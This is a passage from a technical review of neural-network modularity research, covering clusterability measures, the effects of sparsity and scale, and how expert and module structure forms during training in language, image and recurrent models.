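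Penalties look more effective on other measures. In their game-playing networks, Soligo and colleagues found that modules were significantly more isolated with any version of a connection penalty than without one, even when the penalty ignored the distance between neurons. Isolation is an absolute measure, the share of connection weight that stays inside a module. A penalty can raise it just by removing connections between modules, whereas Filan and colleagues' comparison excludes any improvement that also appears in the shuffled copies.

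Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* that L1 penalties can also increase functional modularity. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to do five calculations on the same pair of binary numbers, a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They measured how much each weight affected each answer. Their modularity score is high when each important weight matters mainly to one calculation, whether or not those weights form separate groups in the graph.

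Without a penalty, this score rose only modestly between 1,000 and 5,000 epochs. The final medians for the three sets of weights were, in order, 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277. With an L1 penalty of strength 5, the median in the third set rose from 0.516 to 0.883 over the same period. The first set remained much less specialized, plausibly because all five calculations start from the same two numbers. An L2 penalty of the same strength gave lower scores than L1 in the later layers.

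Shi and colleagues also kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation and set the others to zero. In networks with the stronger L1 penalty, a small set of weights preserved almost all of the accuracy on that calculation, while accuracy on the others fell. Without a penalty, the sets were larger and preserved less of the accuracy on their calculation.

These results are consistent with Filan and colleagues' finding about L1, because different calculations can rely on different weights even if those weights connect to the same neurons, which leaves the graph without a clear division. More training also had a larger effect here with a penalty, so the trend over time can depend on the training method as well as the measure.

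### Convolutional networks are less consistent

After pruning, small convolutional networks were not reliably more clusterable than their shuffled copies, although pruning had made the difference easier to see in fully connected networks. VGG, a deeper convolutional network trained to classify the small color photographs in CIFAR-10, was clearly more clusterable than its copies only when Filan and colleagues combined dropout with pruning.

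A low n-cut is especially weak evidence for VGG because its depth makes it look clusterable even before training. Comparing it with shuffled copies corrects for this, and most of the VGG results then look much less impressive. Filan and colleagues also found that many published networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, so the exceptions do not extend to all convolutional networks.

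Filan (2024), summarizing later in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, writes that trained networks are "typically" more clusterable than untrained ones but only "often" more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

### Separable tasks do not reliably produce separable weights

If training creates modules because a task has separate parts, a task that is easier to split should produce more clusterable weights. Filan and colleagues tested this with "halves" datasets, in which every image consists of two smaller pictures side by side. The two pictures always belong to the same class in one version but can belong to different classes in the other, where it is therefore useful for the network to process each side separately before combining the results.

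Networks trained on different halves outscored their shuffled copies by a wider margin than networks trained on matching halves did, but this was because their shuffled copies scored worse. Their own raw n-cuts were no better, so the networks would have been no easier to take apart.

A second pair of datasets, for convolutional networks, stacked the two pictures in separate color channels. Networks trained on different pictures were somewhat more clusterable on both measures than networks trained on matching pictures. This is better support for the idea, but the two versions differ in more than how well the task splits. When the pictures match, either one is enough to identify the class, so the network has less information to combine.

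Filan and colleagues tested whether separable tasks produce clusters by training networks on two mixtures of MNIST digits and LINES, an artificial image dataset. In one mixture, every class contained both kinds of image. In the other, classes 0 to 4 contained only lines and classes 5 to 9 only digits, so a network could in principle have handled the two kinds in separate modules with separate outputs. They trained five networks on each dataset, with and without dropout, but the n-cuts did not show the pattern expected if separable tasks produced the clusters. Together with the memorization result, this makes it unlikely that such tasks are the main source of the clusters, at least in networks of this size.

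The groups can still have a function. In the dissertation, Filan compared groups found by clustering with random groups of the same size from the same layer. One test disabled each group and measured the loss of accuracy, overall and for each class. Another searched for images that strongly activated the whole group, to see whether its neurons respond to similar features. Some, but not all, of the clustered groups were more important or more coherent than the random ones.

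How well the groups performed also depended on whether neurons were grouped by their weights or their activity. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the activity-based groups differed clearly from random groups in the second test. A low n-cut can therefore help researchers choose which neurons to examine together, but they still have to check what those neurons do.

### A later test with a different score

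The closest thing to a replication is *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), which adapts Filan and colleagues' method to cluster one layer of connections at a time. Its score is the share of the squared weights that lies inside the clusters, so a higher score means a more clusterable layer. If all k clusters are the same size, a random layer should score about 1/k.

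A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 scored about 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 for chance, and its score fell as the number of clusters increased. Clustering by how the weights changed together during training gave slightly better results. Golechha and colleagues concluded that ordinary training leaves the clusters heavily entangled. They found much the same in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters:

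| Clusters | Expected by chance with equal clusters | Pythia-70M after ordinary training | After fine-tuning for clusterability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Even the score of 0.601 may not indicate real clusters. K-means can produce clusters of unequal size, and if one cluster had 72% of the neurons on both sides of the layer and the other had 28%, random weights would score 0.72² + 0.28² = 0.60. Searching for a good division can also raise the score by chance. Comparing against an untrained network or shuffled copies would account for both effects, but Golechha and colleagues compared their results only with 1/k. Their study therefore cannot confirm or refute Filan and colleagues' finding that training makes networks slightly more clusterable than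 shuffled copies.

The last column of the table shows how much more clusterable a network can become if training rewards it. Those values come from two epochs of further training with a term that rewards weight inside the clusters. Golechha and colleagues assigned neighboring neurons to clusters of equal size, and training moved the weights to fit, so they didn't need to find natural clusters first. In a one-layer transformer trained with this reward from the start, every part became completely clusterable, and the network still solved its task, addition with remainders.

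The change also affected how the language models worked. Golechha and colleagues divided neurons into four modules and switched on one module at a time. In a model fine-tuned without the reward, no single module was enough for about 30% of the predictions that the full model got right. In the model fine-tuned with the reward, the figure was about 1%. Ordinary training evidently leaves unnecessary connections between modules, because the usual training objective doesn't favor removing them.

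## Are larger networks more clusterable in their weights?

There is no good evidence that larger networks are more or less clusterable in their weights than smaller ones. No published study seems to plot the n-cut or Q against width, depth or parameter count within one family of trained image classifiers or language models. The nearest substitute is a set of six image networks that Filan and colleagues scored, but whether the larger ones are more clusterable depends on how we read the scores.

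### Six image networks and three readings

Filan and colleagues downloaded the weights of the six networks, which were already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. VGG networks are plain stacks of layers. ResNets add shortcuts that carry a signal around some of the layers, and Inception-V3 sends it through parallel branches. The number in each VGG or ResNet name is the number of layers. Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups and compared it with 100 shuffled copies. The table also includes the standard parameter counts for these designs, in millions.

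| Network | All parameters | Parameters in convolutional layers | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 | 15 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 5.0% | 22 |
| VGG-19 | 144 | 20 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 4.2% | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 11 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 21 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.9% | 57 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 23 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1.4% | 60 |
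| Inception-V3 | 24 | 22 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 1.1% | 5 |

By the raw n-cut, the larger ResNets are much more clusterable. About 66% of a group's connection weight leaves the group in ResNet-18, compared with only about 34% in ResNet-50. But the shuffled copies of ResNet-50 are almost as clusterable, at 35%. The n-cut fell by 3.8 from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 in the trained networks and by 4.3 in the shuffled copies.

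The percentage difference therefore gives the opposite result. ResNet-18 is 7.2% below its shuffled copies and ResNet-50 is only 1.4% below, so learning seems to have added less clustering in the larger network. The difference doesn't shrink steadily with size, since ResNet-34 has the smallest of the three.

In standard deviations, the difference rises from about 2 to about 60, which would make the larger ResNets look far more clusterable again. Almost all of that rise comes from the unusually large spread among ResNet-18's shuffled copies, whose n-cuts had a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.001 for ResNet-34's. Chance differences average out in larger graphs, but ResNet-34 has less than twice as many connections between channels as ResNet-18, which should reduce the spread by only about a quarter. The clustering algorithm may have found poor divisions for some of ResNet-18's copies,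 since Filan and colleagues found the results less stable for these networks. If ResNet-18's spread had also been 0.001, its difference would have been about 600 standard deviations and the trend would have reversed.

Inception-V3's result is another reason to distrust this column. Its p-value of 0.02 means that one of the 100 shuffled copies scored at least as well as the trained network. If the copies' scores followed a normal distribution, a score nearly 5 standard deviations below the average should occur less than once in 10,000 shuffles.

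The comparison between the two VGG networks is inconclusive. VGG-19 has a lower n-cut than VGG-16, but it is closer to its shuffled copies, whether the gap is measured as a percentage or in standard deviations. In the ResNets, those two measures move in opposite directions.

Of the three readings, the percentage difference best indicates what training adds, and it suggests that training has a weaker effect in the larger networks of both families.

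### Architecture explains more than parameter count

The VGG networks have by far the most parameters and some of the highest n-cuts. Most of those parameters are in the fully connected layers at the end, which Filan and colleagues left out of the graph. The six networks are much closer in size when only convolutional layers are counted, but size still doesn't explain their n-cuts. ResNet-34 and Inception-V3 have about the same number of convolutional parameters, yet Inception-V3's n-cut is less than half of ResNet-34's.

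The n-cut does fall with each step up in accuracy across the six networks, from ResNet-18, which is the least accurate at 68.2%, to Inception-V3, which is the most accurate at 77.6%. The shuffled copies come in the same order, although shuffling should destroy what a network has learned. The order must therefore come mostly from the networks' designs and the distributions of their weights, rather than from better networks learning a more modular structure.

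Depth is one likely cause. A plain chain of equal layers, with the same total weight between neighboring layers and no learned structure, can be divided into 12 blocks of consecutive layers. With 24 layers, each block has two layers and the n-cut is 5.67. With 48 layers, each block has four, the n-cut falls to 2.79, and Q rises from 0.44 to 0.68. Real networks have layers of unequal width and sometimes shortcuts, so these figures don't predict results for the ResNets, but they show how strongly depth can affect both measures.

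The step from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 also changes the building blocks. ResNet-34 mainly uses 3 × 3 filters, while two of the three layers in each ResNet-50 block use 1 × 1 filters. In the weight graph, a filter that links one channel to another becomes a single edge, whether it has nine parameters or one. ResNet-50 has roughly five times as many connections between channels as ResNet-34 but only about 17% more parameters. A difference in n-cut between the two networks could come from the new blocks, the extra layers or the extra connections.

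ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 give the cleanest comparison because they use the same kind of block and layer widths and differ mainly in depth. But Filan and colleagues scored only one copy of each. Across ten small pruned networks that they trained without dropout on pictures of clothing, the standard deviation of the n-cut was 1.7% of its average. Similar variation in the ResNets could easily hide or reverse a difference between 0.9% and 1.4%, but it would be less likely to do so for a difference between 0.9% and 7.2%.

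The training method can matter more than the design. When Filan and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with dropout and pruning, its average n-cut was 6.341, which is 21% below the average for its shuffled copies. Without either, it was 8.189, more than twice the shuffled average of 3.819. The network was the same size before pruning in both cases. The table can't serve as a scaling study because different teams designed the six ImageNet networks and didn't train them to isolate the effect of size.

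### Large models can become separable, at a cost

Language models offer even less direct evidence. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), another version of the study that scored Pythia-70M, uses the same measure, the share of squared weight inside clusters. With two clusters, Pythia-70M scored about the same as the paper's small image network, although it has roughly 260 times as many parameters. This is only weak evidence against a trend with size, because the layers come from different kinds of network.

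Golechha and colleagues also trained models to raise this score. Pythia-70M reached 0.966 with four clusters. The other models were small image networks, a one-layer transformer, GPT-2 small and Gemma-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters.

Pythia-70M's score of 0.966 overstates how separate its clusters are, because squaring the weights makes weak connections count for very little. With four equal clusters, three quarters of all possible connections run between clusters, so this score means that a typical connection between clusters is about 11% as strong as one inside a cluster. If the weights inside and between clusters have distributions of similar shape, the connections between clusters still carry about a quarter of the total absolute weight, which is what the n-cut measures. Random weights would put three quarters there, so training separated the clusters substantially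 but not completely.

It is unclear how much accuracy a network loses when it is made more separable. The one-layer transformer still solved its task. For GPT-2, Golechha and colleagues measured how separable each matrix could become before performance dropped, so that result cannot show a loss. They conclude that the models they studied lost no overall performance on the tasks tested, but after fine-tuning on chemistry questions, the separable version of Gemma-1B did worse than the ordinary one. They do not report how much worse. Gemma-1B was their largest model, but it was also the only one they trained on chemistry, so the loss may be unrelated to size.

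Golechha and colleagues give a theoretical reason why clustering could hurt wide layers. A layer can represent many more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, which is known as superposition. The number of nearly independent directions available for features grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Splitting a layer into four separate clusters confines each feature to a quarter of the neurons, which divides the exponent by four, so wider layers lose a larger share of their possible features. Whether this loss hurts the model depends on how many features it needs, which the researchers leave open.

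Separable weights also brought less specialization than Golechha and colleagues had hoped. In the separable network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network specialized in particular classes too. In Gemma-1B, clusters did not specialize in kinds of chemistry problem with or without the extra training. When Golechha and colleagues left only one module active in layer 5 of GPT-2, the separable model did much worse than the ordinary one, and in 80% of its test cases no single module was enough. This conflicts with their finding elsewhere that almost every prediction had at least one module that was enough.

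The clearest benefit of separability was smaller circuits, the parts of a network needed for a given task. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than circuits in the separable one. Finding circuits by repeatedly removing connections takes a lot of computation, so Golechha and colleagues compared circuit sizes only in their simpler models. It isn't known whether the benefit grows or shrinks with network size.

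### Scarce resources and specialization

Larger networks might specialize less if networks divide up their work only when they are short of neurons or connections. The best support comes from Béna and Goodman, who varied the number of neurons in each half of their two-part networks, the number of connections between the halves, and how often the two digits matched. Specialization was strongest when neurons or connections were scarce.

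When each half received only its own digit, the number of connections between the halves had the largest effect on specialization, because those connections were each half's only source of information about the other digit. When both halves received both digits, the number of neurons mattered more, and the halves began to specialize at about the size where one half alone could no longer recognize both digits. Strongly correlated digits prevented specialization in either arrangement, because each digit gives a lot of information about the other.

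These networks gained neurons while their task stayed the same. A half with 100 neurons has spare capacity because it still has only two digits to recognize. Developers usually train larger language models on more text, and those models learn things that smaller ones don't. Specialization in Béna and Goodman's experiment seems to depend on capacity relative to the task, and that ratio need not rise as models grow. The result supports the narrower prediction that a network will specialize less if it grows while its task stays the same.

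Their formula for Q points to a separate way in which size could matter. For two halves with n neurons each and a fraction p of the possible connections between them, it is:

Q = (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)]

Q does not depend on the number of neurons. With p = 0.01, it is 0.49 at any size, but the number of connections in each direction is p × n², or about 6 for halves of 25 neurons, 100 for halves of 100 and 10,000 for halves of 1,000. When each half sees only its own digit, the number of connections drives specialization, so larger networks should specialize less at the same Q. Two networks of different sizes may therefore differ greatly in function even if their structural scores are equal.

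None of this shows whether larger networks form clusters on their own, because Béna and Goodman built the two halves into the wiring. They also caution that their small networks and simple tasks may have prevented specialization.

### Wider networks with the same number of connections

In one setting, larger models seem to divide into parts more cleanly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code, forcing most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

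Gao and colleagues then tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set accuracy while holding everything outside the circuit at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well.

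In a study of model size, models widened without adding layers or nonzero weights predicted text better and had smaller circuits. Doubling the width while keeping the same number of connections halves the average number per neuron and allows more ways to arrange them. This reduces the need for a neuron to serve several purposes.

In ordinary scaling, by contrast, a wider dense model gains connections as well as neurons. Gao and colleagues studied these changes separately. Adding neurons made the circuits smaller, while allowing more nonzero weights at a fixed width improved prediction but made the circuits larger. We can't tell from their experiment which effect on circuit size would dominate in a dense model.

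Training the sparse models on more text improved their predictions but generally enlarged the circuits, so by this measure longer training made the models less modular.

A small circuit also need not form a cluster in the weight graph. The circuit for quotation marks depends on two neurons and two attention channels, but it uses only nine of their 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the wiring alone gives no obvious reason to treat these components as a separate module. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues thought the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. They measured neither the n-cut nor Q. If they had, the wider models might have scored better by chance alone, since random graphs with fewer connections per node have a higher maximum Q.

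*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds support for the effect of sparsity, but not of size. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, which is not true of Pythia-70M, the dense model used for comparison.

It is uncertain how far these results extend. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models as capable as the leading dense ones.

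### The missing sweep

The studies closest to a sweep over width and depth cover only part of it or measure something else. *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance* (2025) varies both modularity and depth, but it imposes the modular wiring and measures how well the networks classify images. A mild division into communities improved performance in five-layer networks but worsened it in eight-layer networks. The paper attributes this to each layer letting a neuron receive information from farther away in the graph, so that depth changes how much communities restrict the flow of information. Deeper networks may therefore gain less from modular wiring, but the result doesn't show what wiring they would learn by themselves.

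Filan and colleagues tried something similar with the starting weights. They randomly assigned each neuron one of ten labels, strengthened the connections between neurons with the same label, weakened the rest, and then trained the networks as usual. In fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, the clusters survived, and after pruning the average n-cut was 5.750, compared with 9.200 for the shuffled copies. Pruned convolutional networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. This was true of both small networks trained on digits and the much larger VGG, which suggests that the kind of network mattered more than its size. But the convolutional networks also started with weaker clusters, so the difference may not be due to the kind of network alone.

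Among language models, Wang measured Q only for GPT-2's attention heads. Q may also be a poor choice for comparing model sizes because, as Soligo and colleagues point out, its chance term assumes that any two nodes could be connected, which isn't true of neurons in a layered network.

The Pythia models would be a natural place to start, because their weights are public, although width and depth change together across the family.

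## In what order does modular structure form over a full training run?

In the best-studied case, groups of neurons in a language model took on stable roles early in training, while the roles of individual neurons kept changing for much longer. Part of this difference comes from scoring each group by its average, which can be far steadier than the neurons in the group. In small recurrent networks, modularity appeared in the units' activity before it appeared in the weights.

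The studies that follow a network through many checkpoints measure modularity on different kinds of graphs. Some graphs link neurons, while others link the images the network classifies, so modularity scores from two studies can both rise for unrelated reasons.

### Functional experts in two language models

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, studied the language models T5 and Switch Transformer. T5 is a dense model, in which every neuron helps process every token. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model. Half of its layers contain several separate sets of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to one of them. T5 has no built-in experts, so Zhang and colleagues used clustering to sort the neurons of each layer into 16 groups, the same number as in Switch Transformer, without changing how T5 works.

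They measured how well each neuron's activation predicts the answers to 576 yes-or-no questions, rather than computing the n-cut or Q. Of these questions, 529 are about which of two senses a word has in a sentence, 39 are about whether a statement of fact is correct, and eight come from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. A neuron scores 0.5 on a question if its activation doesn't help tell the two answers apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. An expert's score is the average over its neurons.

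For each question, Zhang and colleagues picked out the top 1% of neurons in a layer and counted how many were in each expert. An expert is a functional expert for word senses, facts or language tasks if it has significantly more of the top neurons for those questions than a random spread would give it (p < 0.001). The modularization degree measures how large the excess is:

degree = (top neurons in the expert / all neurons in the expert) / (top neurons in the layer / all neurons in the layer)

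Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons in 16 experts of 192. The top 1% for each task is about 31 neurons, so the eight language tasks give 248 top places, counting a neuron once for each task where it ranks in the top 1%. An even spread would put 15.5 of these places in each expert, so an expert with 31 would have a degree of 2.

The table shows the share of experts that passed this test in trained versions of the two models, along with the share of random groups of the same size that passed.

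| Type of question | T5 experts | T5 random groups | Switch experts | Switch random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 33.8% | 25.2% | 35.4% | 22.6% |
| Facts | 21.4% | 6.1% | 26.0% | 5.2% |
| Language tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% | 21.9% | 0.3% |

Many random groups of neurons pass the test on word senses because it treats the questions as independent, although the same neurons are often good at several of them. A few such neurons can push a random group over the threshold. The evidence for functional experts is therefore much stronger for facts and language tasks than for word senses.

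Zhang and colleagues divided T5's layers into 96 smaller experts and added noise to about 3% of all experts, chosen for their scores on language tasks. Average accuracy on those tasks fell by nearly 30%, to about the level of random guessing. Above a certain amount of damage, disturbing whole experts did more harm than disturbing the same number of high-scoring neurons individually. But Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the model's knowledge of facts or word senses survived, so their results do not show a double dissociation.

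### Experts settled long before neurons

To see when this structure forms, Zhang and colleagues trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps on 40 gigabytes of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, so their curves start well after the first 165 steps, which Li and Li recorded individually in a different model.

In both T5 and Switch Transformer, the share of functional experts and their modularization degree rose quickly and then stayed fairly level. Switch Transformer took longer to settle, and its share of functional experts fluctuated strongly at around 20,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Switch Transformer is harder to train because an expert learns nothing from tokens that the router sends to other experts.

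The share of functional experts could stay steady even if different experts were functional at different times. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues calculated a stabilization score. For each question, they ranked the experts in a layer by how well they predict the answer, then calculated the rank correlation between the rankings at neighboring checkpoints. A score of 1 means the order did not change. They did the same with single neurons.

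The experts reached a score of 0.9 after about 15% of training, or 30,000 steps. The neurons settled only after about 75%, or 150,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining first builds the modular structure and then refines what each neuron does.

Small changes between neighboring checkpoints can add up, so a checkpoint can have a high stabilization score and still not resemble the final model. There are 34 checkpoints between step 30,000 and the end of training. If the score had stayed at 0.9 and the changes had been unrelated to each other, the final ranking would have had almost nothing in common with the one at step 30,000 (0.9³⁴ ≈ 0.03). The scores kept rising, so the real drift was smaller, but we can't determine how much smaller from the stabilization score alone.

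### Does coarse structure really form first?

Averaging is an alternative explanation, since random changes in 192 neurons partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis 1,000 times with random groups, which settled more slowly than the experts.

A simple model shows what this control can rule out. Let r be the correlation between single neurons' scores at two neighboring checkpoints, and n the number of neurons in a group. Let ρ measure how similar the lasting parts of the scores are within a group, from 0 for random groups to 1 for identical neurons. If each neuron's changes are independent of the others', the correlation between group averages is:

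R = rg / [rg + (1 − r)/n], where g = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

For random groups, R equals r. Averaging cancels the changes, but it also cancels the lasting differences between groups, and the two effects balance. Averaging alone therefore can't explain why experts settled first. With even a little similarity inside the groups, though, the result is very different:

| Correlation for single neurons | Random groups of 192 | Groups of 192 with ρ = 0.1 |
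|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In the last column, groups reach 0.9 when single neurons are only at 0.3, although nothing in the model makes groups form first. The groups are steadier because their members are somewhat alike. The random control supports the claim that neurons in the same expert already had related functions early in training. But the long delay between 15% and 75% is not good evidence that training has a coarse stage followed by a fine one. In real networks, neurons in the same expert may also change together, which would make the experts less steady than in this model.

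Zhang and colleagues took T5's 16 groups from the last checkpoint and applied them to all the earlier ones. This should favor late checkpoints, since the groups fit the finished network best, yet the groups already had distinct functions early in training. The method also cannot detect groups that formed and later dissolved, or show when the final groups could first have been recognized. Clustering each checkpoint separately and comparing the results would show both. Switch Transformer avoids this problem because its experts are built in, but for the same reason it can't show how neurons would have grouped on their own.

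### Recurrent networks: activity before weights

In a recurrent network, the units feed their activity back into each other at every time step. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained a network of 40 such units to remember two independent bits. They calculated Q for two graphs whose nodes are the 40 units. One graph weights each edge by the strength of the correlation between two units' activity, and the other by the strength of the connections between them.

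They divided the units in advance into two halves, the first 20 and the last 20, and added a training penalty on the information the halves share. Because no algorithm searched for the best division, Q would be about zero by chance. Q for the activity graph was −0.016 without the penalty and averaged 0.299 with it. For the weights, Q averaged 0.114 with the penalty.

The Q for activity rose rapidly within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, and the Q for the weights followed more gradually. But these curves include only 10 of the 20 runs, because the other 10 did not develop clear modules in their weights. In one of the excluded runs, one half of the network did almost all the computation and the other half produced mostly noise. This also keeps the penalty low, because noise shares little information with anything.

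A second experiment makes it less likely that the order comes from this selection. Tomoda and colleagues trained networks of 100 units to separate two chaotic signals that had been added together, and averaged the curves over all 20 runs. Modularity again appeared first in the activity.

The order may still be a product of the training method, because the penalty acts directly on activity and only indirectly on the weights. A small change in the weights can make two groups of units much less correlated while leaving most of the connections between them in place. Another penalty, on large weights, seems to remove those connections. In the second experiment, leaving it out reduced the Q for the weights from 0.088 to 0.013 but barely changed the Q for activity, which went from 0.375 to 0.380. These experiments show that functional modules can form without structural ones, but they don't show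 that functional modules form first in networks trained without such penalties.

Gu, Mattar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks*, let the groups form freely. Their network has 120 hidden units and must detect whether an input matches the one five steps earlier. It is a Hebbian network, meaning that some of its connections also change while it runs, depending on which inputs and units are active together. The nodes of the graph are the hidden units, and the edges are correlations between their activity. They trained 120 copies of the network for 1,000 epochs and tested them every ten epochs.

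The number of groups fell early in training, while Q rose almost steadily until the end. The best possible Q is usually higher with more groups, so the drop in their number can't explain the rise. A general drop in correlations might explain it. At the start, most units were active together, which left little to divide into groups, and the correlations later moved toward zero. Gu and colleagues do not compare the trained networks with a randomized baseline, so it is hard to say how much of the increase reflects real groups.

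The units in these modules also changed over the course of a test. Gu and colleagues split each test into 50 short windows and looked for groups across all of them. As training went on, units switched groups between windows more often, even as the groups became more distinct. Removing one group would therefore remove units that belonged to a different group moments later.

Within a single network, modularity (Q) and accuracy both increased during training, so their correlation is unsurprising. Among the 120 copies at the same epoch, the more modular ones were more accurate early in training but less accurate later. Gu and colleagues suggest that very strong modules may limit how many different inputs the units can represent.

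### Image networks: graphs of pictures and graphs of neurons

Some studies of image classifiers report that modularity rises during training, but the nodes in their graphs are pictures, not neurons. *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) builds a graph for each layer by linking each of 500 test photographs to the three that produce the most similar activations in that layer. It groups the photographs by their correct class, such as cat or truck. Q is therefore high when a layer represents pictures of the same class in similar ways, even if every neuron contributes to every class.

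Lu and colleagues followed ResNet-18 and VGG-16 through the first 30 epochs of training. In the deep layers, Q rose almost in proportion to accuracy. In the shallow layers, it stayed nearly flat, probably because these layers detect general features, such as edges and textures, that images of different classes share. This shows where in the network the classes become separate, but not whether the neurons form modules.

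Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, also used pictures as nodes, but linked those whose activations can be combined to reconstruct each other's. Over 100 epochs, Q leveled off sooner in the early layers than in the deep ones. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, dropped every 30 epochs, and each time the layers' graphs jumped toward their final state. A network can therefore seem to settle at a certain point because of its training schedule, whether the nodes are pictures or neurons.

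Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, trained fully connected image classifiers and built a graph for each layer at 20 evenly spaced points in training. The nodes are the 50 most active neurons for each class, and the edge between two neurons shows how often both are more active than usual for the same image.

Classes came to share fewer neurons during training. In the first layer of the network for handwritten digits, the number of neurons among the top 50 for exactly one digit rose from 110 at the first checkpoint to 156 at the last. Eight of the ten digits gained neurons of their own, while the other two each lost one or two.

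The link between modularity and accuracy was less consistent. Mostafa and Mondal calculated several versions of Q, including one that uses edge weights and lets a neuron belong to several groups. In a network with six hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this version and training accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.78 in layers two to five, but 0.42 in the first layer and 0.02 in the last. With a simpler version that doesn't allow overlapping groups, the correlation in the last layer was −0.49. In networks trained on digits with random labels, the correlation was negative in one layer and positive in the other. Those networks reached only 12% accuracy, so there was hardly any improvement in accuracy to correlate with modularity.

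### Routing settles early in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts language models offer another way to time the division of labor, because anyone with the checkpoints can record which experts the router picks. *OLMoE* (2024) describes an open model of the same name with 64 experts in each layer, eight of which process any given token. Its developers defined router saturation as the share of a checkpoint's choices that match those of the final model:

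saturation = average over tokens of (experts chosen at both the checkpoint and the end) / 8

Random choices would give a saturation of 8/64, or 12.5%. After 1% of pretraining (5,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens), saturation had reached about 60% in the fastest layers. At 40% of pretraining, it was up to about 80%, which means the router was picking six or seven of the eight final experts for a typical token in those layers. The choice of the highest-ranked expert settled more slowly.

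This measure compares each checkpoint with the end of training, so it captures slow drift that the stabilization score can miss. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another open set of models, where saturation rose sharply in the first few thousand steps and passed 70% in most layers by the middle of training.

In both cases, routing settled sooner in the later layers, and in OLMoE the first layer was by far the slowest. Saini and colleagues found the reverse order in image networks, but they studied which images a layer represents similarly rather than which experts handle a token, so the findings are compatible. Together, the results mean there is no general rule that modules form from the first layer upward or from the last layer downward.

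Early routing may also reflect a sorting of tokens by vocabulary, which is simpler than a division of abilities. In one layer of OLMoE, certain experts receive nearly every occurrence of particular words, such as days of the week or religious terms. A router could learn this sorting long before the experts have learned much about how to process the tokens.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside the experts afterwards. They scored each neuron's importance for a domain, such as mathematics, medicine or code, by combining its activation, the size of its output weights and the weight the router gives its expert. They then compared the rankings at neighboring checkpoints of OLMoE, OpenMoE and Instella, three families of open models.

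During pretraining, the median rank correlation for neurons was between 0.842 and 0.939, depending on the model family. The experts' rankings were comparatively stable. During post-training, when developers tune a model to follow instructions, the correlation for neurons was 0.997 or higher. Post-training is usually much shorter and gentler than pretraining, which may explain most of the difference.

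This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result in newer models, but it is open to the same objection, because an expert's score again combines the scores of many neurons. Correlations between neighboring checkpoints also depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. For this reason, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which tracks how many tokens keep the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, compares only runs with the same checkpoint spacing.

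Zhou and colleagues' other results suggest that experts only approximately match a model's modules. In six finished models, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. Most of the neurons that mattered to only one domain were in experts where that domain was overrepresented, but those experts usually held neurons for other domains too. Routing can therefore be stable while the modules that matter for a domain are still changing within and across experts.

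### Does modularity level off or fall late in training?

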